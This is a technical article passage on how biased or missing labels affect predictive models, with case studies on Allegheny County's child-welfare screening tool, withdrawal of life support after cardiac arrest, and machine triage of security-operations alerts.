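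Allegheny County still uses the tool, according to the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* web page from its Department of Human Services. The department says there that the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years", while on another page with the same title it says that the score predicts "future involvement in child welfare". Neither description matches the label that developers used for version 2, but only the wording seems to have changed, not the target. The department doesn't announce a new label on the page that mentions harm, and in 2026 Rittenhouse and colleagues still described the score as the risk of removal if the county investigates, although their data end in 2020.

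### Children at risk who stay at home

Suppose the county investigates 100 families. In 10 of them, a court removes a child. In another 30, a child is at risk, but help at home is enough to keep the child safe. In the other 60, no child is at risk. Used as a label for risk, removal misses 30 of the 40 families with a child at risk, so its miss rate, μ, is 75%. A model that predicted removal perfectly would put the 10 families at the top of its list, but it would not necessarily rank the 30 above the 60.

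The label also depends on how well the help works. If a new service keeps more families together, their records will show no removal, and a model trained on those records will treat similar families as safe.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, call this mismatch the construct gap. They warn that a county guided by such a score could investigate mainly the families it will separate. It would then miss children it could have helped at home, and families would come to see it as an adversary. But the county chose removal because it is the most serious result and depends less than other recorded outcomes on one employee's opinion.

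Hospital records provide a partial check on the choice, because they also cover children whom the county never investigated. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that children in high-risk calls had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital visit for an injury and 1.46 times the odds of a visit for an injury suggesting abuse. They also looked at cancer, which a tool that detects abuse shouldn't predict. Among all children, the link with cancer was weak enough to be due to chance. But among children who were not Black, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer (with a confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43, which excludes 1) and 1.60 for injuries suggesting abuse. That undermines their conclusion that the score identifies only abuse-related injuries.

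### Inferring agreement from single verdicts

Hotline workers' verdicts might show which of the other families need help, since the workers are trying to judge risk and not just predict removal. But they also make mistakes, and a model trained only on their verdicts would learn those too. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the verdict as the label only where workers would agree with one another, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. If several workers had judged every call, researchers could simply count how often they agreed. In practice one worker judges each call, so the researchers have to infer agreement:

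1. Train a model on the recorded data to predict whether a worker would send a call for investigation. Adjust its probabilities so that, among calls given a 95% chance, workers investigated about 95%.
2. Select the calls for which this chance is above 95% or below 5%, and for which the worker did what the model predicted.
3. Estimate how much each worker's past decisions influence each of these predictions.
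4. Drop the calls whose predictions depend on too few workers, or on workers whose decisions push the prediction in opposite directions.
5. Label the remaining calls with the verdict. Label the other investigated calls with the recorded outcome, which here is removal within two years.
6. Train the final model on the combined labels.

Steps 3 and 4 are necessary because workers don't receive calls at random. Suppose one worker takes nearly all the calls on weekend nights and never investigates those about teenagers who stay out late. The first model would predict "no" for such calls with great confidence, only because of that worker's habits.

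To measure that person's influence, researchers could give the worker's calls slightly more weight, retrain the model and see how its predictions changed. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For worker h and call x, the influence is

−(1/n) × ∇P(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ G,

where n is the number of calls the worker handled. G is the sum of the gradients of the model's loss on those calls, and it gives the direction in which they push the model's parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, and its inverse converts that push into an estimated change in the parameters. The gradient ∇P(x) then converts the change in parameters into a change in the prediction for this call. The calculation needs a loss with second derivatives, so it works for logistic regression and neural networks but not directly for decision trees.

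The researchers then rank the workers by their influence on a call and compute an average rank, weighted by influence. If ten workers have equal influence, the average is 5.5. If one has 91% of the influence and the other nine have 1% each, it is 1.45. For the Allegheny data, De-Arteaga and colleagues required an average above 4 and more than 80% of the influence in the direction of the predicted verdict. They also accepted calls on which every worker's influence was negligible.

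The method can't learn from what workers hear on the phone. If a verdict depends on the caller's account, the recorded data won't predict it with 95% confidence, so the call won't qualify. The final model learns how workers consistently respond to facts in the records, such as a history of substance abuse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate overall as the outcomes alone if, among the calls that take the verdict as their label, the verdict is at least as likely to be correct as the outcome. This follows because the labels on all other calls stay the same. Whether the condition holds is an empirical question that can't be settled with the data.

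### Calls that workers never investigate

Removal is also a selective label, because the county can learn whether a child needs to leave home only if it investigates. The developers trained version 2 on 45,801 records of children whose calls led to an investigation, out of 82,211 records.

Importance weighting, which researchers also tried on card fraud, counts each investigated call five times if workers investigate one in five calls of that type. It fails if workers always screen out a type of call, because there are then no investigated calls of that type to weight. The method requires every type of case to have some chance of selection, which statisticians call the positivity assumption. Experts are likely to violate it when they find a type of case easy and all give the same answer. Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers, as researchers did with bail judges, doesn't help either,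 because no worker investigates these calls.

A model trained only on investigated calls scores screened-out calls by extrapolating. Suppose workers always screen out calls about older teenagers who miss school, because a school programme handles those cases. Some of these teenagers' families have long records with the county. Among investigated calls, which mostly concern younger children, removal is more common when the family has a long record, so the model may give the teenagers high scores that no investigation has ever tested.

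*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, an earlier paper from the same line of research, proposed filling the gap with the workers' verdicts. If workers would investigate a type of call less than 5% of the time, the researchers add those calls to the training data with the label "no" and can then apply the usual weights to the rest. This is more selective than the crudest form of reject inference in lending, because it copies workers' mistakes only where nearly all of them would make the same one.

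The paper tried this on Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2014, and it made almost no difference. The first model could confidently predict many investigations but few refusals, so there was little to add. The model trained on removals also already gave low scores to the calls that workers confidently screened out. In a second, partly artificial dataset, the researchers made confident refusals common and assumed they were all correct. The model trained only on outcomes scored some of these screened-out calls much too high, and adding the verdicts fixed the problem. A test on investigated calls alone would not have revealed it. This result shows how serious the gap could be, but it doesn't show that real refusals are correct.

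### Simulated experts, good and bad

To test the full method, De-Arteaga and colleagues needed cases where they knew the truth, so they simulated decisions about emergency department patients. The recorded outcome was admission to hospital. They counted patients as truly needing priority if they were admitted, were over 65 or were in severe pain. Twenty simulated experts recognised most of these patients but did badly on the "hard" ones, who were younger and not in pain but would need admission. In other simulations, the experts were biased against women.

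The table shows each model's AUC for ranking patients by their need for priority.

| Simulated experts | Outcomes only | Verdicts only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at random on hard patients | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Get about three-quarters of hard patients wrong | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Half of them refuse priority to every woman | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| All refuse priority to 80% of the women who need it | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
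| One sees 95% of the women and refuses them all | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| All refuse priority to every woman | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The combined labels helped even where a model trained on verdicts alone ranked patients worse than chance. Experts who are wrong about a group of patients three-quarters of the time don't reach the 95% threshold, so those patients keep their outcome labels. Experts do reach it for older patients and those in pain, about whom they have reliable knowledge. The researchers built that knowledge into the simulation, so the gain shows that the method can extract it where it exists.

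The influence check matters most in the fifth row, where one expert saw nearly all the women. When De-Arteaga and colleagues loosened the check to require only 10% of the influence to point in the predicted direction, the AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.60.

The last row shows the failure mode, in which every expert refuses every woman. The experts agree perfectly and their agreement doesn't depend on any one of them, so no setting of the influence check can detect that they are wrong. In a version where outcomes appear only after a "yes", the model trained on outcomes alone also got worse, because its training data included no outcomes for women, but its AUC of 0.70 was still better than the 0.59 for combined labels.

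### Results on real calls

The researchers then used 46,544 Allegheny calls from 2010 to 2014, before any tool could influence the verdicts. They trained the models on verdicts, removals or both. They held back two other records for testing: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the county offered the family services. For each model, they took the highest-scoring quarter of investigated calls and counted how many had each outcome.

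The model trained on removals was much better at finding removals than the model trained on verdicts, but much worse at finding substantiated allegations and families who were offered services. Hotline workers had therefore been picking up forms of risk that the removal label leaves out. The model trained on combined labels did considerably better than the removal model on substantiation and services, and it remained good at finding removals. Relaxing the thresholds to include more verdicts made this model worse at predicting removal and better at predicting substantiation and services.

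These results have two weaknesses as evidence that agreement means the workers are right. First, substantiation and services are also judgements by county employees, who visit the family knowing that a colleague thought the call was serious. If hotline workers and investigators share a mistaken belief about some kind of family, that belief will look like knowledge in the test. Second, only investigated calls have outcomes, so the test cannot show whether workers were right to screen out the others.

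### Agreement for the wrong reasons

People may agree because they are following a rule. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* gives the example of defendants whom the law makes ineligible for bail, such as some people charged with murder in New Hampshire. Every judge detains them, and the paper treats this consistency as probably indicating correctness. But the judges may not have made a prediction. If developers labelled these defendants as people who would miss court, they would turn a legal rule into a claim about behaviour.

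Shared bias is a realistic possibility at the hotline. Before the hotline had the tool, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, calls about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about white children. Among calls with the same risk score, which workers couldn't see at the time, the difference was still 6 points.

The 95% threshold keeps out most biases of this size, but it can magnify those near the threshold. Suppose workers investigate 97% of calls of some type about Black children and 90% of those about white children, and one investigation in ten leads to removal in both groups. If the data let the model tell the groups apart, only the calls about Black children are labeled with the verdict. Out of every 100 calls in each group, 97 about Black children and nine about white children are then labeled "yes".

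De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest a parity check to warn of such problems. Developers take two models, one trained on outcomes and one trained on combined labels, and calculate the share of each group that each model flags. They then compare how much the gap between groups differs from one model to the other. The check needs no information about who was really at risk, so developers can run it on any dataset.

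For the same reason, it can't show whether the verdicts are biased. In the simulations with biased experts, the gap between women and men moved by 59 percentage points in the failure mode, but it also moved by 10 to 21 points in the three cases where the combined labels didn't reduce overall accuracy. Sometimes a gap ought to change. In the health programme that used cost as a proxy for need, labels closer to real need would have flagged more Black patients. An unchanged gap doesn't prove fairness either, since the outcomes may be biased in the same way as the verdicts.

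In the Allegheny data, calls involving Black children made up 40.5% of all calls, 48.8% of the top quarter chosen by the removal model, and 50.0% of the top quarter chosen with combined labels. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe this as a preliminary sign that the verdicts don't add racial bias. They also say their evaluation is not a recommendation to use the method in child welfare, which would require a broader assessment.

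### When the tool displayed wrong scores

A software fault in the first version of the tool let researchers examine what information workers' verdicts contain. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so although most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, some were far off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with the workers' decisions. They studied 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding calls that the county was legally required to investigate.

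Workers paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but which calls they chose changed. Among calls that a correct score would have marked for investigation by default, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

If workers had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated calls with the same score equally often, whether or not it was correct. They did not, as these figures for displayed scores between 11 and 15 show:

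| Displayed score | Share investigated | Share of those investigated that became cases for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers were less consistent at spotting scores that were too high, and clearly corrected for them only at the top of the scale. They investigated 57% of the calls that the tool wrongly marked for investigation by default, compared with 66% of all calls marked for default investigation.

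The overrides show that the verdicts contained information missing from the displayed scores. Workers had heard the call and could open the correct records, so the information could have come from either. A correct score would already have included the records, and we can't tell from the study how much workers would have added to it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed. New employees who have always had a score may be less likely to notice when it is wrong.

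*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026), which analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, also suggests that workers use such scores selectively. Caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm relied too much on the past and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision. This helps keep their verdicts independent of the tool, but it doesn't show that they were right to disagree.

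Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the tool, found that introducing it reduced the racial gap in decisions to investigate by 3.3 percentage points, mainly among high-risk calls. They also report fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms for both Black and white children. But they define these errors by whether the child was later removed from home, so an investigation that led to help at home but no removal would count as a false alarm.

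The default for high-risk calls also makes it harder to infer agreement from newer verdicts. If supervisors almost always accept the default for some type of call, a model of their decisions will predict acceptance with high confidence, and the influence check will show that no single worker is responsible. But the agreement would come from the tool's own recommendation, unless workers recorded a verdict before running it, as radiologists ideally would.

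## Coma after cardiac arrest, where the verdict brings about the outcome

If doctors wrongly decide that a comatose patient will never wake up, and the hospital withdraws life support, the patient's death looks like proof that the doctors were right. This differs from a hotline worker wrongly screening out a call, which leaves the county with no record of the outcome.

A cardiac arrest cuts off the brain's supply of oxygen, and many people remain in a coma after resuscitation. More than 150,000 Americans enter hospital after resuscitation each year, according to *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025). Doctors have to judge whether a comatose patient could wake up. Most families continue treatment if the doctors think the chances are good, but stop it and let the patient die in comfort if the doctors see no chance. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication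 in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawal of treatment because of a predicted poor outcome is the most common cause of death among these patients.

### How a prognosis confirms itself

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Tests suggest severe brain damage, so his doctor and family agree to withdraw treatment, and he dies. The decision may well have been reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake. Mertens and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that makes itself come true.

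Doctors therefore find out when they were too optimistic, because the patient stays in a coma, but when they were too pessimistic the patient dies and they seem to have been right. In *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication*, 68 of the 69 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment because of a poor prognosis died in hospital. Anyone who counted those deaths as correct forecasts would conclude that the doctors were almost never wrong. For the same reason, the tests doctors use to make a prognosis look more accurate than they are.

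Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, point out that a family may reasonably stop treatment while recovery is still possible, for example because the patient would not have accepted the likely quality of life. A withdrawal therefore isn't always a prediction that the patient can't recover, and recording such a death as "could not have recovered" treats the family's choice as a medical fact.

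### What a model learns from these deaths

Suppose doctors regard a sign as ominous, but it is unrelated to recovery. A hospital treats 100 patients with the sign and 100 without it, and 20 in each group would recover if treatment continued. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90 patients with the sign and 10 without it. In each group, 20% of the patients who stay on treatment recover.

| | With the sign | Without the sign |
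|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Would recover if treatment continued | 20 | 20 |
| Treatment withdrawn | 90 | 10 |
| Recorded as recovered | 2 | 18 |

A model trained on these records predicts a 2% chance of recovery for patients with the sign and 18% for the others. The whole difference comes from the doctors' decisions. The noise rate here is the share of potential recoveries missing from the records, which is 90% among patients with the sign and 10% among the rest.

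If doctors then rely on the model and withdraw treatment from everyone with the sign, none of the next 100 such patients will recover. When the model is tested on the new records, its forecast of 2% recovery will look slightly too optimistic. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) is about such models, which are both accurate and harmful.

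Leaving out the patients who died after doctors withdrew treatment would solve the problem in this example. Two of the remaining ten patients recovered in one group and 18 of 90 in the other, which is 20% in both. This works only because these doctors' decisions were unrelated to the patients' real prospects. Real doctors tend to withdraw treatment from the patients who are worst off, so those who remain have better prospects than the whole group, just as the defendants whom judges release tend to be lower-risk. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, which would reduce the self-fulfilling effect but also shift the data towards these healthier patients.

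Without further assumptions, the records give only a wide range for how many patients would have recovered with continued treatment. In the group that Elmer and colleagues studied, 26% of patients had a good outcome. The figure would have been 86% if treatment had continued and everyone whose outcome was uncertain had recovered.

### Expert estimates of what would have happened

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists from several countries to estimate the missing outcomes for 1,431 patients who had died at one American hospital. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors might have withheld aggressive treatment, such as dialysis, without recording the decision.

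The experts met on video calls, in groups of three or four. A presenter went through each patient's history, brain scans and EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) and answered questions. Each expert then separately estimated the counterfactual outcome, here meaning the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 hours of the experts' time.

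| Experts' estimates of the chance of recovery | Patients |
|---|---|
| All 1% or less | 518 (36%) |
| Some above 1%, some not | 686 (48%) |
| All above 1% | 227 (16%) |

The 1% line matters because doctors often use it when they discuss withdrawal. Elmer and colleagues emphasise that at least one expert put the chance above this line for 64% of the patients. But that percentage depends on how many experts they asked. If three experts each independently had a 30% chance of giving a figure above 1%, at least one would do so for 66% of patients. At least one expert gave a figure above 10% for 14% of patients, and all the experts did so for only 18 patients. The estimates suggest that some of these patients could have recovered, but not that most would have.

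### Ten ways to fill in the missing labels

Schoeffer and colleagues used the panel's estimates to test how much the choice of labels matters. Their data covered 2,676 patients, of whom 1,650 had died after withdrawal. They trained ten models that differed only in how those 1,650 patients were handled. For some models they left these patients out, for some they guessed the outcomes from the hospital's records, and for the others they used the panel's estimates in various ways. The table shows five of the ten models.

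| Patients who died after withdrawal | AUC on known outcomes | Share of these patients given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Labelled "no recovery" | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Given the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Given all three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Given the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |

The ten models' AUCs ranged only from 0.921 to 0.927, so a hospital that tested them on known outcomes would have no reason to prefer one. But if the hospital withdrew treatment from everyone whose predicted chance was 1% or less, about half of the patients in the right-hand column would be kept on treatment or taken off it depending on which model it chose.

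For 323 patients, or about a fifth, at least one model gave a chance of 1% or less while another gave more than 10%. The models also ranked patients differently, with 74 people in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's, so moving all the probabilities up or down wouldn't make the models agree. Schoeffer and colleagues call this situation label indeterminacy, meaning that some labels are unknowable and every way of filling them in relies on an arbitrary choice or an assumption that nobody can check.

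The count of 323 includes disagreements with models that few experts would defend. The most common disagreement, over 202 patients, was between labelling everyone "no recovery" and copying the most similar known patient. Leaving patients out and using the experts' average disagreed this sharply over only two patients. But labelling these deaths "no recovery" is widespread in medical research, leaving them out is also common, and those two approaches disagreed over 111 patients.

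Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that developers should consider predicting something knowable instead, such as how experts judged similar patients. A doctor could also see how much the prediction changes with the choice of labels, and ask for a second opinion when it changes a lot.

### Training on outcomes and estimates together

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, kept recovery as the target but treated outcomes and expert estimates as different kinds of evidence. They had data on 2,497 patients from the same research programme. The outcome was known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. Three to five experts had assessed each of the other 1,429, whose outcome was unknown. In the title, "treatment-induced" refers to outcomes that treatment decisions make unobservable,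 though 562 of the 1,429 patients had died of organ failure or another arrest.

To turn the experts' categories into labels, Shen and colleagues gave each category its highest value, such as 5% for "1% to 5%", and used 75% for "more likely than not". They then averaged the values for each patient. If three experts answer "no chance", "up to 1%" and "1% to 5%", the label is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3, or 2%. Using each category's lowest value would give 0.3%, which is below the 1% line. The researchers found that lower values hardly changed the comparison between finished models, but they did not retrain the models on those values.

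During training, a neural network tries to minimise

L = L_known + λ × L_expert.

L_known penalises the model for giving a low probability to what actually happened to a patient with a known outcome. Patients who recovered count once, and those who didn't count ω times. L_expert is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the experts' average for the unknown cases. The developers can adjust two weights:

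- λ sets how closely the model should follow the experts. At zero, it ignores them.
- ω sets how much the known failures to recover count. At 1, the model learns from a group in which 68% of patients recovered. At 32, the 342 failures count as 10,944, so recoveries make up only about 6% of the total, and the model's predictions fall.

Shen and colleagues included ω because most patients with unknown outcomes probably had poor prospects, and the model can learn about such patients only from the known failures.

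### Scoring known and unknown cases separately

The researchers tried 42 combinations of the two weights and compared the networks with other kinds of model, including XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. They scored known and unknown cases separately, using patients the model had not trained on. For known cases they used the AUC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. For unknown cases they measured the average gap between the prediction and the experts' average.

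| Model | AUC, known | Brier score, known | Gap from experts, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, known cases only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 40.5 points |
| XGBoost, unknown cases labelled "no recovery" | 0.873 | 0.193 | 14.0 points |
| XGBoost, unknown cases given experts' average | 0.878 | 0.173 | 16.4 points |
| Network, known cases only (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41.0 points |
| Network, moderate weights (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12.2 points |
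| Network, strong weights (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5.3 points |

The three networks have almost the same AUC because they rank the known patients about equally well, but their probabilities are very different. The network trained only on known cases predicts far higher chances of recovery for the unknown cases than the experts do. The network with strong weights is close to the experts but gives much too low a chance to people who recovered. Both networks that used expert estimates give less accurate probabilities for known patients than a constant guess of 68%, which would have a Brier score of 0.218.

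Some loss of accuracy on cases with known outcomes is expected. Suppose 200 patients have identical early records. Doctors continue treatment for 100 of them, and 60 recover. They withdraw it from the other 100, who experts estimate had a 4% chance of recovering with continued treatment. If the experts are right, a new patient with this record has a 32% chance of recovering if treatment continues. A model that correctly predicts 32% will look too pessimistic compared with the 60% recovery rate in the known cases, and too optimistic compared with the experts' 4% estimate.

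If the experts' estimates are right, counting every past patient once gives the best probability for a new patient, and the XGBoost model trained on the experts' average roughly does this. Heavier weights bring the model closer to the experts on unknown cases by making it too pessimistic about patients in general. Shen and colleagues instead treat the balance between the two scores as a choice for practitioners, based on the clinical harm each kind of error does.

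Part of the conflict probably arises because these models used only nine early facts, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain, while the experts also saw brain scans and EEGs. A model that included the scans and EEGs might be able to tell the 60% patients from the 4% patients.

The gap from the experts is also a poor test of whether a model has learned their judgement. Labelling every unknown case "no recovery" brought XGBoost's predictions closer to the experts' estimates than training it on the average of those estimates did. The same was true of the two other kinds of model that the researchers tested this way. Most expert estimates are near zero, so a model can score well by being pessimistic about everyone. The strong network had a similar problem, as it lowered its predictions even for the 225 patients whom every expert had given more than a 1% chance of recovery, for whom a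 pessimistic forecast would be most dangerous.

### Reasons to trust or doubt the experts

The panel gives researchers several opinions on each patient, so they don't have to infer agreement from single verdicts, as researchers had to in the child-welfare study. Elmer and colleagues showed 34 cases to the same experts again at least a year later, and the typical answer did not change. They also included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts, and no expert put any of these patients' chances of recovery at 25% or less.

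That second test was fairly easy. The experts saw information up to the patient's discharge from hospital, which may have included signs of improvement. The 30 patients had also stayed on treatment long enough to recover, so they may have looked quite different from patients whose doctors stopped treatment. And because all 30 recovered, the test can't show whether the experts overestimate the chances of patients who wouldn't recover.

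The bigger concern is that the experts, too, had learned from patients who died after withdrawal, and had never found out which of them might have woken up. They also knew that every patient in the main review had died. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than those from elsewhere. They may have shared their colleagues' pessimism, though Elmer and colleagues suggest that the outsiders may have been less certain because they didn't know the hospital.

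As with the hotline workers, agreement among the experts can't reveal a bias they all share, and a model that learned the bias would score well against them. No later event can show that a patient who died after withdrawal would have recovered, whereas in breast screening, follow-up eventually reveals many of the cancers that radiologists missed. The estimates are still more informative than labelling every such death "no recovery", because they allow for mistakes. Researchers should treat the estimates as opinions and report results with and without them.

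### Places and periods with little withdrawal

A random audit would mean continuing treatment for some patients against their families' wishes. Researchers can instead study patients whose treatment continued for other reasons. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients from eight German hospitals. All had been in a coma for at least three days, and none had treatment withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome, meaning at most moderate disability.

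Some early signs had been misleading. Doctors treat a lack of response in the pupils and corneas as a bad sign, but 5 of the 29 patients who had their reflexes tested in the first week and later did well showed no response. By the second week, this was true of only 1 of 33. At the hospital that Elmer and colleagues studied, half of the withdrawals for poor prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. A quarter of the patients who recovered there took more than 91 hours to wake up, so some of the early withdrawals could have involved people who would have woken up.

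Combining signs worked better. None of the 16 German patients who still had at least two bad signs in the second week had a good outcome. Goetze and colleagues note that recommended pairs of tests also gave no false alarms in two larger studies, one in South Korea and one in Italian hospitals that did not withdraw treatment. This is good evidence that doctors can identify some patients who won't recover, but 16 patients are too few to show that the chance of recovery is as low as 1%. Even if 17% of such patients could recover, all 16 would fail to recover about one time in 20. As with the card-fraud audits, confirming a limit of 1% would take 299 cases without an exception.

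Goetze and colleagues also looked at 39 patients whom they had excluded because life support was withdrawn early. These patients' test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly under continued care, which suggests that most of them would probably not have recovered. This finding doesn't apply to withdrawals in the first day or two, because the study enrolled only people who were still in a coma after three days. Doctors and families also knew the test results, which may have affected later care.

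*Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* also describes patients who stayed on treatment despite poor findings, and long-term follow-up found no unexpected recoveries. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* reports that doctors at a hospital in Seoul withdraw life support only for organ donation, and that no patient in the study had it withdrawn in 2024 or 2025. Records from such hospitals could be used to test a model trained elsewhere. Doctors can still influence the outcomes in these records, because a doctor who expects a patient to die may treat them less intensively without withdrawing life support.

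Withdrawing treatment later would also help. The STEPCARE trial, described in *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest*, rules out withdrawing treatment in the first 72 hours because of a poor neurological prognosis alone, and the researchers will assess patients after six months. This should show some recoveries that earlier withdrawal would have prevented. Patients whose doctors withdraw treatment on the fourth day will still have no usable outcome.

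## Security alerts and the correction of analysts' wrong verdicts

A company that discovers an intruder can often search its logs for alerts about the intruder that an analyst dismissed months earlier, and correct those verdicts. A verdict on a patient who died after life support was withdrawn can't be checked this way, because nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken up. Still, the company would prefer to find its analysts' wrong verdicts before an intruder's actions reveal them.

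A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for break-ins. Software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as an unusual sign-in, and an analyst either closes the alert as benign or escalates it for investigation. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues write in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (2025) that organisations often receive more than 10,000 alerts a day. Only a negligible fraction are confirmed as break-ins, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

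### Where wrong verdicts come from

An analyst who has closed 200 harmless alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and may check it less carefully. Analysts at outside security firms also have to switch between customers whose networks they only partly know. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes these conditions at Sophos, which monitors many customers' systems. On some days, a misconfigured rule there floods the queue with alerts. An analyst may then close 300 near-identical alerts at once, and if one is a real attack, it gets the same label as the rest.

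A new analyst may also close an alert that a veteran would escalate. Some attacks look harmless to everyone until much later. *CORTEX* (2025) cites an IBM report's figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Until someone discovers the breach, any related alerts that analysts closed stay on file as benign.

The process corrects wrong escalations better than wrong closures. At Sophos, an alert that an analyst closes is labelled benign immediately, while an escalated alert usually gets its label after an investigation. Investigators therefore catch many false alarms, but nobody routinely reviews the closed alerts. As a result, the labels have a low ν and an unknown μ.

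### A system trained on analysts' verdicts

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues built, predicts whether an analyst would put a new alert into an investigation. It doesn't learn that a particular internet address is dangerous, because the same address may be part of an attack this week and harmless the next. Instead it looks at how analysts have recently treated similar alerts:

1. The system assigns the alert to a category, based on the rule that raised it or on its title.
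2. It calculates what share of alerts in that category analysts investigated over the past day, week and month, both for this customer and for all customers.
3. It does the same for each user account, machine or other item that the alert mentions, and keeps the highest share.
4. It adds the share of similar alerts that analysts labelled malicious, the time since the category last appeared, and a few fixed facts about the alert.
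5. A model made of many decision trees turns all this into a score. The system closes alerts that score below a threshold and ranks the rest for analysts.
6. The analysts' new verdicts update the shares within five minutes.

This lets the system react to a new attack without retraining, but a wrong verdict affects later alerts just as quickly. If an analyst mistakenly closes the only two alerts of a new kind, the investigation rate for that kind is 0%, and the system may close the third without showing it to anyone.

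Turcotte and colleagues started with 1.2 million alerts from six months. They removed the 728,834 that the system itself had closed, so that it wouldn't learn from its own decisions. Analysts had investigated 161,886 of the remaining 474,034. On these alerts the model's AUC was 0.93, and a suitable threshold would have removed 34% of the queue while closing 1.5% of the alerts analysts had investigated.

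In live use, the system handled about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. To measure its mistakes, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts the system was about to close, with every category equally represented so that rare ones were included. The estimated miss rate was 1.36%, which Turcotte and colleagues equate to less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. The sample also provided later models with verdicts on alerts that analysts would otherwise never have seen.

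This check resembles the random audits in card fraud, but here another analyst verdict decides whether the system was right. If the analyst also dismisses a well-disguised attack, the system's closure counts as correct. The 1.36% therefore measures how often the system closes alerts that analysts would have investigated, and the share of real attacks it misses could be higher.

Most of the wrongly closed alerts did little damage, because the same attack also set off other alerts that the system passed on. In two cases the system passed on no other alerts from the attack, and both times the cause was analysts' earlier mislabelling. Customers report most mislabelled alerts, so the labels are usually right by the time Sophos retrains the model. Until a label is corrected, though, the shares in steps 2 to 4 use the wrong verdict. Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to verdicts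 from experienced analysts and to verdicts that several analysts have reached, but leave both ideas for future work.

In another test, on a public dataset of simulated attacks where the true source of each alert was known, the system removed 95% of the alerts from the queue and missed 9% of the malicious ones. A simple rule based on how often each category had been malicious missed 12% for the same reduction. The past verdicts in this test were all correct, so analysts' errors did not cause the misses.

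Newer systems that use language models can inherit analysts' errors too. *REFINE* (2026), from researchers at Baidu and East China Normal University, describes an agent that revises its triage rules when analysts' decisions diverge from them. This helps when a company changes its priorities. But if tired analysts start closing a type of alert they used to escalate, their decisions look the same as a change of policy.

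### Learning what to send to an analyst

Jalalvand and colleagues use analysts' corrections differently, to train a model that decides which alerts a person should see. A classifier first gives each alert one of five priorities. The model then either accepts that priority or defers the alert to an analyst, who confirms or corrects the priority. The model is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more points.

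The model loses 5 points if it defers an alert and the analyst agrees with the classifier. If the analyst corrects the classifier, the model earns points according to the alert's true priority. The last column follows from these numbers and includes only the immediate points.

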